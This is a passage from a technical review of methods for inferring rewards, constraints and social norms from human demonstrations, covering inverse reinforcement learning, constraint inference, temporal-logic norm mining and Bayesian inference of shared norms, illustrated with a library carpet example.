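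The noisily rational model gets rid of this particular solution, since it predicts that people with a constant reward wander at random. Others remain. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which ones for a close relative of the model, in which a parameter λ plays the role of 1/β. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and let γ be the discount factor. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

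f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed policy, and v turns out to be the value of each state under it. Since the choice of v is free, there are as many suitable reward functions as there are ways to assign numbers to states. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A library with 100 positions and 4 possible moves has 400 rewards to determine. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each position must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each position.

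In the library, v could be 6 on the carpet and zero elsewhere. The formula then subtracts about 6 points from a visitor's reward for stepping onto the carpet and adds them back for stepping off. The total reward for each complete crossing is the same as before, so behaviour doesn't change, and no number of observed walks can show whether visitors are indifferent to the carpet or hate getting onto it and love getting off.

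This does no harm as long as nothing else changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that if the noisily rational model is correct, the learned reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This guarantee holds only for the environment where the learner watched the demonstrations. Suppose the robot has stored the refund as a reward for "moving east from the far edge of the carpet", and the staff then put up a glass barrier there. If the robot maximises the learned reward, it would push against the glass repeatedly, collecting 6 points each time.

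### Aims and mistakes

So far the learner has assumed that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Suppose it drops this assumption and tries to learn from the same walks both what visitors want and how well they pursue it. At least three accounts then fit every detour:

- Visitors want to stay off the carpet, and they plan well.
- Visitors want to be on the carpet, and they reliably choose the worst route for it.
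- Visitors want nothing in particular, and walking along the windows is just what they do.

Observing more walks won't distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same walks. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones either, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises their result as showing that if a learner looks for the simplest combination of reward function and behaviour model, there will always be degenerate solutions that fail to solve the problem. In the example, the second account differs from the first by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planning, and the third is simpler than either.

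People can still distinguish each other's aims from their mistakes because they already know a lot about what humans usually want and which errors they tend to make. The theorem implies that a robot needs such knowledge too, from its designers or another source. One possibility is to learn the behaviour model separately from the reward function. Shah and colleagues tried this two-step approach in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that it faces significant practical challenges.

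The issue arises for norms whenever somebody crosses the carpet, because her walk looks the same whether she is breaking a rule on purpose, she hasn't noticed the carpet, or there is no rule.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

Any model of human behaviour that designers supply will be wrong to some degree. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and don't care about risk, but psychologists have long had evidence against both assumptions. How much such errors matter depends on the model. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each common model tolerates, given unlimited data.

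The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. The noisily rational model does much better. It leads to the right optimal policies provided that people take the best action more often than any other and take every action at least sometimes, however the remaining probabilities fall. Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder, and the only error the model then tolerates is a wrong β. A wrong β is harmless here because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged, so the learner ends up with the right rewards on a different scale. (In the carpet calculation it did matter, because the learner had fixed the cost of a step in advance.)

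Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers typically choose it somewhat arbitrarily. They noted that their criterion was strict, because it required exactly the right optimal policies, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer.

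Their 2024 paper on sensitivity replaced the strict criterion with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and can be at most 1. It found that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the reward, but it leaves open how often this happens with real people. A more encouraging empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, also found large errors, but they shrank as the behaviour model improved.

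Demonstrators are often still learning the task, but most methods assume that their policy is fixed. In the library, a first-time visitor may walk along the windows because she hasn't discovered the direct route, and a robot that takes her for an expert will count her walk as evidence for avoiding the carpet. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested the effect of this assumption in a simulated grid. Across 150 runs, an observer that ignored learning hardly ever raised the probability of the true reward function above 4%. An observer that allowed for learning, but had a key parameter wrong, still gave the true function a probability of at least 20% over a wide range of settings. So a roughly correct model of learning was far better than none.

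### Ways to narrow the candidates

**Several environments.** Cao and colleagues proved that a second environment can remove nearly all the ambiguity. Their result applies when the learner knows the policies of two agents who have the same reward function but different discount factors, or who live in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. Either no reward function fits both agents, or the learner can determine it up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the glass barrier example, visitors who are indifferent to the carpet won't push against the glass, and a robot that observes this can discard the reward function that rewards pushing.

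The theorem assumes that both policies are known exactly. If they are estimated from limited data, small errors in the estimates can lead to large errors in the inferred reward when the two environments are too alike. The theorem also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which is reasonable for one person's tastes but not for norms. If visitors avoid the carpet in one library and cross it in another, there may be no single reward function that fits both. The learner could at least take this as a sign that something other than taste was involved.

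Extra assumptions can single out one reward function from the many that fit a person's behaviour, but they add no evidence that it is the right one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform its alternatives by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps and whether the person is on the carpet. This leaves a few weights to estimate instead of 400 rewards. But if every detour passes the windows, a bonus for being near a window explains the behaviour as well as a penalty for the carpet does, and the answer depends on which feature the designer included.

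A robot could ask a visitor whether she would cross the carpet if nobody were looking. Her answer would be direct evidence of whether she is following a rule or her own taste, which the robot can't learn from watching her walk if other people are always around. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows that the robot is trying to learn from her and can choose her actions to teach it.

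### Taking the carpet rule to another library

Suppose the robot has correctly learned that its visitors behave as if crossing the carpet lost them 6 points, and it now uses their reward function as its own. This works in the library where it learned the number, as long as the layout stays the same.

The robot then moves to a second library, where nobody minds people walking on the carpet. Crossing takes 6 steps there and the way round takes 11. The robot counts crossing as 6 steps plus a penalty of 6, or 12 in total, so it takes 5 unnecessary steps on every trip, even though visitors walk across the carpet in front of it. Back in the first library, the staff close the window route for repairs, and the only other way round takes 13 steps. The robot now crosses the carpet, despite the librarian's disapproval, because 12 is less than 13.

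The penalty is too high for one library and too low for the other, so no single number would suit both. The robot has stored a fact about a community as if it were a fact about carpets. Visitors to the first library avoid the carpet because of what others there expect and how they react, and someone who moved to the second library would soon stop avoiding it. The robot would also cross the carpet whenever the detour was long enough to outweigh the penalty, but a community may not accept a long detour as an excuse.

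In Li and colleagues' formula, the newcomer's reward is the task reward minus λ times the sanction. A better design would store these two terms separately, so that a robot moving to a new community could keep its knowledge of desks and steps and replace only the sanction term. Constraint inference methods go further and keep prohibitions out of the reward function. Two earlier attempts kept norms as rewards but gave each norm its own reward function.

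### One reward function for each norm

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that norms apply only in some contexts. For example, a domestic robot should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom that may be occupied, but that norm doesn't apply in the kitchen.

Their method separates the state, which concerns the robot's task, from the context, which affects only which norms apply. It learns one reward function for the task and one for each norm, together with an activation function. For every combination of state and context, the activation function gives each reward function a score of at least zero, and the scores add up to 1. The robot then maximises the weighted sum

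R = score₀ × R₀ + score₁ × R₁ + … + score_K × R_K,

where R₀ belongs to the task, or else it simply follows the reward function with the highest score. The learner assumes noisily rational demonstrators and adjusts the rewards and the activation function together to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

The separation also greatly reduces the computation needed. In one of the two test scenarios, a robot waiter crosses a room of 15 by 15 squares on its way to the kitchen. It should serve guests who want something and keep away from those who don't. With five guests who may or may not want service, there are 32 contexts, and merging them with the 225 positions would give 7,200 states. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of states, so the merged problem takes about a thousand times as much computation as one with positions alone. Using six separate reward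 functions, one for the task and one per guest, would take only six times as much as positions alone.

After learning from 500 simulated demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the expert. In the other scenario, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner and should meet her at a supply point only when she needs a break. The car eventually helped as often as the expert did and rarely got in the way. Guo and colleagues compared their method with three established algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. The running time of all three grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points, while the new method's grew linearly. The fastest of the three, a Bayesian algorithm, was still quicker than the new method at the sizes tested. It also learned to serve five guests, but with five supply points it was worse than the new method at helping the runner.

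The method could represent the carpet rule properly, as a reward function that is active in the first library and inactive in the second. But it needs a specification of what counts as context and demonstrations that cover the relevant contexts. A robot entering a third library would have neither. Guo and colleagues also assume that nothing the robot does affects the context, which excludes asking the librarian for permission. Neither simulation includes a community. The "norms" are rules for when to approach somebody, and the demonstrators follow them because the researchers programmed them to.

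### MORAL: several experts and a few questions

*MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) is a two-stage method for learning from demonstrators who disagree.

In the first stage, the method uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to learn a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. This trains an agent to imitate the expert and a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the reward comes from the second network.

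In the second stage, the method looks for weights w that combine these reward functions into one. It shows a person two recorded runs of the agent and asks which is better. If r(i) lists the scores of run i under each reward function, the model of the person's answer is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(w·r(i)) / (exp(w·r(i)) + exp(w·r(j))).

This applies the same noisily rational model to a choice between two runs. After each answer, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution over the weights, and the agent continues training on the average weights. The method picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights, so it needs few questions.

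In the first test, an agent in a burning room could fight the fire or escort six lost people to safety. It had a hand-written reward for fighting the fire and learned the reward for helping from 50 demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues compared their approach with a well-known method that learns a single reward function from comparisons alone.

| | People saved (of 6) | Time steps spent on the fire | Questions asked |
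|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40 | 25 |
| Comparisons alone | 5.62 | 12 | 1,000 |

The comparison favours MORAL because it used the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, while the other method used only answers. It still suggests that demonstrations can replace many questions.

The second test is more relevant to norms. The agent delivers packages in a grid that also contains people who need help, dirty tiles and fragile vases. One expert helps people and the other cleans tiles, but both avoid the vases. With 25 questions, the agent learned to divide its time between delivering, helping and cleaning in roughly the preferred proportions. Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and answered the questions maliciously, always preferring the run in which more vases broke. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because the reward functions learned from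 the two experts both penalised breaking vases and no weighting of them could reward it.

This suggests a way to separate norms from preferences. Behaviour shared by all the experts is a candidate norm, while differences between them may reflect preferences that somebody has to choose between. Agreement is fallible evidence of a norm, however, because experts may share a habit as easily as a rule. The protection also depends on every reward function being combined. When the researchers included the delivery reward, which ignores vases, the agent broke more vases as the weight on deliveries increased.

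All the demonstrations and answers came from programs. Real people answer less consistently, and when the researchers made 10% of the answers random, the agent matched the intended priorities noticeably less well. The method also has a single person choose the weights, even though weights are needed because the experts disagree. Peschl and colleagues expected that learning a separate reward function for each expert might be infeasible for large collections of real demonstrations.

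They also reported that an agent trained afresh on one of the learned reward functions did worse, apparently because the reward had become entangled with the behaviour of the agent trained alongside it. Such a reward function is hard to reuse in another robot, let alone in another community. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly target this entanglement. They propose learning a reward model directly from expert data, without training an agent, so that people can inspect, correct and reuse the model. It could consist of modules that switch on and off with the context, much as in Guo and colleagues' method. Malomgré and Simoens suggest using it to learn and update social norms from records of successful interactions.

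The proposal includes a toy illustration but no experiments. Its reward measures how closely a situation resembles the expert data. Unless somebody supplies examples of bad behaviour, anything the experts didn't do gets a low score. This model would be easier to correct than MORAL's, but it would give the walk along the windows the same high score whether visitors took it out of habit or because of a rule.

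## Inferring prohibitions and time-dependent rules from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning represents prohibitions as constraints, or limits on permitted behaviour, separate from the reward function. This is meant to stop a robot from crossing a carpet it should avoid when the detour gets long. The learner starts with a known reward function for the task and looks for constraints that would explain why people pass up the most rewarding options.

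Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most reward functions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". Designers can often write down the task easily, but the prohibitions are harder because so many of them go unsaid. For example, nobody has to tell a driver who wants to arrive quickly not to endanger pedestrians.

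### Ten detours

Suppose that in a smaller library it takes 4 steps to cross the carpet and 6 to go round it. Each step costs one point and β is 1. If nothing forbids crossing, the noisily rational model gives

P(long route) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

The probability that ten visitors in a row all take the long route is then about 6 in 10 billion. If a constraint rules out the carpet, only the long route is left, and the probability is 1. The ten detours therefore multiply the odds of a constraint by about 1.7 billion. Even a learner that initially gave the constraint a one-in-a-million chance would be almost certain of it.

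This certainty depends on the reward function being right. Suppose the view from the windows is worth 4 steps to visitors, and the designers didn't know this. The long route then effectively costs visitors 2 points instead of 6. Each visitor takes it 88% of the time, and ten in a row do so with a probability of 28%. Ten detours should therefore multiply the odds of a constraint by less than 4, but a learner whose reward function omits the view multiplies them by 1.7 billion and infers a prohibition that doesn't exist. Each further detour makes the learner more confident, and the mistake is revealed only when somebody crosses.

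### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. It gives every possible walk a weight of exp(β × reward). The probability of a walk is its weight divided by the total weight of all permitted walks. A new constraint doesn't change the weights of the walks people took, but it reduces the total, which makes those walks more probable. The best constraint rules out the walks with the most combined weight, and therefore the highest combined probability under the model, without ruling out any demonstration.

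Without further limits, the best-fitting solution would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only simple constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature, such as being on carpet. Their algorithm adds the constraint that most improves the fit, recalculates and repeats. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

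The first test used a grid of 9 by 9 squares and 100 simulated demonstrations. The algorithm found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on one diagonal move, because nobody heading for the goal would have made that move. For the same reason, watching people walk to the library desk can't reveal a rule against climbing on the shelves. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data closely, but many of them were false.

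In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had estimated the reward function from recordings of people walking through the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. Earlier recordings are a good safeguard against overlooked reasons, such as a liking for the windows, because those reasons would already have shown up in them. But a newcomer rarely has recordings from before a norm existed.

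The volunteers were avoiding an object, so this test provides little evidence about norms. Scobee and Sastry count anything infeasible or prohibited as a constraint. In their example of a car, the speed limit and the engine's limited power are both constraints. The algorithm would therefore infer the same constraint whether visitors were forbidden to cross the library carpet or physically unable to.

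Like the basic version of plan recognition, the algorithm can't infer a rule that even one demonstrator has broken.

### From lists of constraints to neural networks

Checking every state and action individually is impossible when a robot's position and movements vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to give each combination of state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Their method repeats three steps:

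1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's.
3. Adjust the network so that it gives lower scores to what the agent does and the expert doesn't. A penalty discourages it from forbidding more than necessary.

In the main tests, simulated robots earned reward for covering distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards, but a region behind the starting point was off limits. The trained robots performed as well as the experts. Anwar and colleagues then applied the constraint learned from an ant-like robot to two others, one with two disabled legs and one with a different body and task. Both reached expert level. Two simpler methods also prevented violations after the transfer, but their constraints were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored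 the constraint.

These robots had new bodies but were subject to the same constraint. Moving to a new community is harder, because the robot would need to know why the constraint exists. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with an expert who takes a longer route because a lion is sitting on the lower bridge. An observer can conclude that it should avoid that bridge "for some unknown reason", which is enough to save it from the lion. In the library, however, the reason determines whether the rule applies to robots, whether it applies elsewhere and whether a librarian can grant an exception.

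More recent work mostly makes constraint inference more efficient or more cautious. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attaches a confidence level to the constraints it learns. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points for new demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. A library robot could do this by asking someone to carry a book between two points on opposite sides of the carpet. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that infers one constraint from several tasks, which should help because a peculiarity of one task is unlikely to recur in all of them. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains agents to imitate demonstrators who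 comply with several constraints of different types.

Some of this research is about physical safety. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies constraint learning to quadcopter collision avoidance, where it makes little difference whether a constraint is a norm.

### Rules about order and time

Anwar and colleagues learn constraints that depend only on the current state and action, but many norms also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a library visitor may leave with a book only if she has checked it out.

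Linear temporal logic, which dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli on computer programs, can express such rules. Its formulas are built from propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "on the carpet". These are combined using "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", along with four operators for time: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until".

| Formula in words | Rule in the library |
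|---|---|
| always (not on the carpet) | Never step on the carpet |
| eventually (book at the desk) | Bring the book to the desk at some point |
| (not outside) until (book checked out) | Check the book out before leaving |
| always (if borrowed, then eventually returned) | Return whatever you borrow |

"Until" also requires its second part to come true at some point, so a visitor who stays in the library for ever without checking the book out doesn't satisfy the third formula. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so no finite record can prove a violation of the fourth rule; even a book that has been missing for ten years might still come back tomorrow.

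### Searching for a formula

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents a method for inferring temporal logic formulas from demonstrations. The method scores each candidate formula on how well it explains the behaviour and how short it is.

The method measures fit by violation cost, the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a record for the rest to satisfy the formula. (Later steps count for less, which the example here ignores.) If a visitor spends 2 of her 10 steps on the carpet, her violation cost for "never step on the carpet" is 2. The method then subtracts the violation cost of an agent that moves at random. If visitors average 0.2 and a random agent averages 3, the score is −2.8, and lower is better. The subtraction eliminates trivial formulas that any behaviour would satisfy. An occasional violation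 makes the score a little worse but doesn't rule out the norm, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it would.

The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the more promising formulas. It can return several formulas, from short ones that fit roughly to long ones that fit closely. Kasenberg and Scheutz demonstrated the method in two simple simulated environments.

Norm mining can infer false prohibitions because it compares observed behaviour with random behaviour. Visitors on their way to the desk never enter the corner behind the photocopier, but an agent moving at random often would, so "Never enter that corner" gets a good score even though no such rule exists. Constraint inference is better here because it assumes that people are heading for the desk.

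An experiment in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) illustrates the problem, although the researchers present the result as a strength. They applied the method to demonstrators that followed no norms and only maximised randomly generated rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that followed the inferred formulas earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. So treating someone as a norm-follower can be a good way to predict or imitate them, but the method will also find "norms" where there are none.

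### Learning which norm matters more

Norms can conflict. For example, a care robot might have to go through someone else's private room to reach a resident who has fallen. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, estimate the relative importance of norms from what people do when norms conflict.

The norms must be known in advance. The algorithm gives each one a weight and assumes the demonstrator tries to minimise the weighted sum of the violation costs. It then adjusts the weights until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour as closely as possible.

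In the test, an agent started in the bottom-left corner of a 3 by 3 grid. One norm was to spend as much time as possible in the top-left corner, and the other was to stay out of the square between the two corners. One move in five went in the wrong direction, so the agent could slip into the forbidden square even from the middle column. The table shows how the demonstrator's behaviour depended on the ratio of the second norm's weight to the first's.

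| Demonstrator's behaviour | Ratios that produce it | True ratio | Inferred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad square | Below 1.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Goes round by the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Gives up on the good square | Above 14 | 15.7 | First norm gets no weight |

In the first three cases, the inferred weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the algorithm gave some weight to a decoy norm against being in the good square, and its policy was partly wrong.

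The exact ratios are impossible to recover because different ratios can produce the same behaviour, as all those between 1.82 and 9.5 do. More varied conflicts would narrow the range. If library visitors accept a detour of 13 steps to stay off the carpet but cross it when the detour is 30 steps, a robot learns roughly how much the rule matters to them. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge makes the algorithm impractical for real systems.

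### Consent in a care setting

Kasenberg and colleagues also compared norm inference with inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated care task. A patient can signal that she wants care or that she no longer wants it, and the robot should give care if and only if her most recent signal was consent. Each signal has a 10% chance of occurring at each step, so the robot usually has to rely on an earlier one.

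They ran inverse reinforcement learning 500 times, each time with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every run, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of the steps. According to them, this happened because the correct action depends on the last signal, which the current state usually doesn't contain, but the inferred rewards lead to policies that depend only on the current state.

The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The state included whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so a robot could have followed the norm, at least from the first signal onwards, by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The learner couldn't find this policy because it attached rewards only to states. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records that it gave care, and the signals arrive at random. With rewards attached only to states,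 the same action is therefore best in every state, and the robot would either always give care or never give it. A reward that depended on both the state and the action could have produced the right behaviour.

The general argument still holds. Suppose two visitors stand at the library exit with the same book, and only one has checked it out. If the state doesn't include the checkout, no reward based only on the present state and action can distinguish them. Designers could add the checkout to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that the designers would need to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm.

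The comparison was also one-sided, because they didn't run norm inference on the care task. They argue that the method could find the consent rule in principle but would take a long time in practice. The rule's formula has 15 symbols, and even with three propositions, there are more than ten trillion formulas of that length, though many are equivalent.

### Obligations in a supermarket

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search by using very simple rules. If every demonstrator who reaches a given state takes the same action, their learner treats that action as obligatory. If demonstrators take different actions there, it treats each of these as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden.

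They tested this in a simulated supermarket whose norms included not shoplifting, not blocking the exit and not bumping into people. In the first task, the learner had to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of its own training. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 attempts to perform well.

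The comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary learner had no demonstrations to copy. More importantly, most of the 278 "obligations" are probably just steps on an efficient route to the baskets. The demonstrator was a trained agent that took the most efficient route it could, so it would tend to take the same step whenever it was in the same place. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a supposedly obligatory action may simply be the best one. The learner's avoidance of norm violations also depends on having demonstrations without violations and on every action having its intended effect. If something unexpected pushes the learner into a position that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action.

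A second algorithm looks for more general obligations. It finds places that all the demonstrators visited and checks what changed between one such place and the next. From two complete shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These steps are much closer to what people would call the rules of a supermarket, and an agent could use them to explain its actions ("I had to pay before leaving the store"). But only paying is clearly a norm. Putting food in the basket is the purpose of the trip, and the algorithm cannot distinguish norms from purposes.

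### A robot that learns what belongs to whom

The robot in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) learns mainly from people's corrections. If somebody stops it from taking a mug by saying "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it shouldn't pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The visitors' detours around the carpet don't reveal the reason for avoiding it.

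The robot stores norms as short conditional rules, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". When someone forbids an action on an object, the robot looks for a rule that covers this case while covering as few permitted cases as possible. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule. A person can also give the robot a rule directly.

The robot can also use the rules to infer ownership. If it knows that it mustn't throw away other people's things and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, it can use Bayes' rule to raise its estimate of the probability that the cup has an owner. But the correction could also mean that there is a rule the robot doesn't know yet. Tan and colleagues use a rough criterion to choose between these explanations. If the robot's current rules conflict with more than 10% of the permissions that people have given it, it looks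 for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about ownership.

In simulations with 20 blocks, three owners and three norms, the learned rules were 99.5% accurate when the robot knew who owned what and people had told it the permissions for every block. Accuracy was 76% when it was unsure about ownership and people had told it the permissions for only a quarter of the blocks. Assuming that everything is allowed would have given 58%. When the robot had to clear the blocks away without breaking the norms, it made about 6 mistakes in dealing with all 20, compared with 15 for a robot that couldn't learn.

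Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot. The robot refused when a person asked it to throw away an object that it believed belonged to someone else. When that person then claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot threw it away. It knew the norm correctly but could not judge whether someone was telling the truth about the facts.

### Rules compared with rewards

The main advantage of explicit rules is that people can read and correct them. A librarian who sees "always (not on the carpet)" can tell the robot that the rule applies only to wheels. She couldn't make that correction to the numbers in a reward function or to the neural network of Anwar and colleagues, which learns prohibitions but doesn't output them as readable rules.

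Rules can also transfer better to new settings, depending on how the learner expresses them. "Never step on the carpet" still makes sense after the staff rearrange the furniture, but an obligation to go north from a particular square does not. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their simple obligations transfer poorly to supermarkets with other layouts. But a robot can also wrongly apply a general rule, or a learned penalty, in a new setting, such as a library where nobody minds people walking on the carpet.

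Absolute prohibitions can also make a task impossible. If the carpet is the only way to the desk, a robot that must never cross it can't deliver any books. Weighting the norms solves this problem, but it brings back the trade-offs that constraints were supposed to prevent and the difficulty of estimating the weights.

The most serious limitation of rules is probably their vocabulary. Tan and colleagues' robot can learn rules about owners, colours and areas because its designers gave it those concepts. It could not learn that people may use a colleague's mug only after asking, because it cannot represent the order of events. Temporal logic can represent that order, but the robot would still need a proposition for "has asked" and a way to recognise when it is true. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that their method depends on such propositions and point out that inverse reinforcement learning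 usually depends on hand-picked features too. They suggest that a neural network could learn the propositions from sensor data, but this might make the rules harder to understand.

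## Inferring norms that a whole group shares

Norms constrain everyone in a group, while tastes vary from person to person. A learner can use this difference if it tracks who did what. If visitors who want different things all avoid the same carpet, a shared norm explains this better than a coincidence of tastes. Inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference usually miss this evidence because they treat a set of demonstrations as coming from one typical person.

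### Six visitors, or one visitor six times

Suppose the library robot starts out 10% confident that there is a carpet norm. If there is one, each visitor breaks it 5% of the time. If there isn't, half of all people always avoid the carpet because they dislike walking on it, and the other half always cross it.

The robot sees six different visitors go round the carpet, once each. Under a norm, the probability of this is 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735. Without a norm, all six must happen to dislike the carpet, which has a probability of 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Bayes' rule gives

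P(norm | six visitors) = (0.1 × 0.735) / (0.1 × 0.735 + 0.9 × 0.016) ≈ 0.84.

Now suppose the robot sees one visitor go round the carpet six times. The probability under a norm is still 0.735. But without a norm only one person has to dislike the carpet, and all six detours then follow, so the probability is 0.5:

P(norm | one visitor) = (0.1 × 0.735) / (0.1 × 0.735 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14.

Watching the same visitor for longer doesn't help. Her first detour raises the probability of a norm to 17%, and each of the next five lowers it slightly, because in this example people who detour out of personal taste always do so, while people following a norm sometimes don't.

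The calculation depends on tastes varying. If 90% of people disliked the carpet, detours by six different visitors would raise the probability of a norm to only about 13%. The calculation also leaves out other explanations that affect everyone, such as a loose floor or a habit visitors pick up from each other.

### An experiment with human observers

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) proposed that people reason in roughly this way, and tested the idea on 200 Americans recruited online. Participants read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey has been watching and can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street, and Darcy can object or stay silent.

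For each story, the researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of five sets of questions. Answers to four of the sets provided the inputs for a Bayesian model, such as how likely the norm was to exist, and how likely Bailey was to return the tray if it did. About 50 participants per story answered the fifth set, which told them what the characters had done and asked how likely the norm was. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's predictions, which were based on the other participants' answers.

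The researchers tried three versions of the model, which differ in how norms influence people, and two reduced versions, one without norms and one without desires. The table shows the correlation between each version's predictions and the participants' average judgements.

| Version of the model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms influence both what people want and what they do | 0.94 | 0.93 |
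| Norms influence what people do, but not what they want | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Norms influence what people do only by changing what they want | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Desires only | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Norms only | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Tan and Ong favour the first version, mainly because participants' other answers implied that norms affect both desires and actions. The littering story supports this choice, but the tray story doesn't, since the first version did no better there than the one without norms. Each correlation is based on only a handful of averaged judgements, so small differences between versions mean little.

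The participants combined evidence from both characters. They thought the norm was less likely when Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey then objected.

Participants' prior beliefs limited what the experiment could show. The researchers had chosen norms that are common but not universal, yet many participants were certain that the norm existed before anyone in the story had acted. Their confidence therefore couldn't rise much when someone complied, though it could fall a lot when someone didn't. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a more alien setting, where participants have no idea what the norms might be. The stories also had only one potential violator and one potential enforcer, so the experiment didn't test whether people distinguish six visitors from one visitor seen six times.

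### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (Zhi-Xuan is the Tan of Tan and Ong) built the same idea into software agents that must act on what they infer. They started from the Markov game, a standard model of several agents in one environment. In each state every agent chooses an action, the actions together determine the next state, and each agent collects its own reward. A norm-augmented Markov game adds three things:

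- Norms. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. It needs the history because a single moment can't show whether a cleaner has met a deadline.
- Beliefs about norms. Each agent starts with a prior over sets of norms. The probability it gives a norm is its probability that all the agents together will comply at least a certain share of the time.
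- A cost of violation, which lowers an agent's reward when it breaks a norm it believes in.

Each agent therefore has its own reward function but assumes that all the agents share one set of norms. If a hungry agent walks past an apple, its own reward function can't explain this, so its restraint is evidence of a rule that would apply to the others too.

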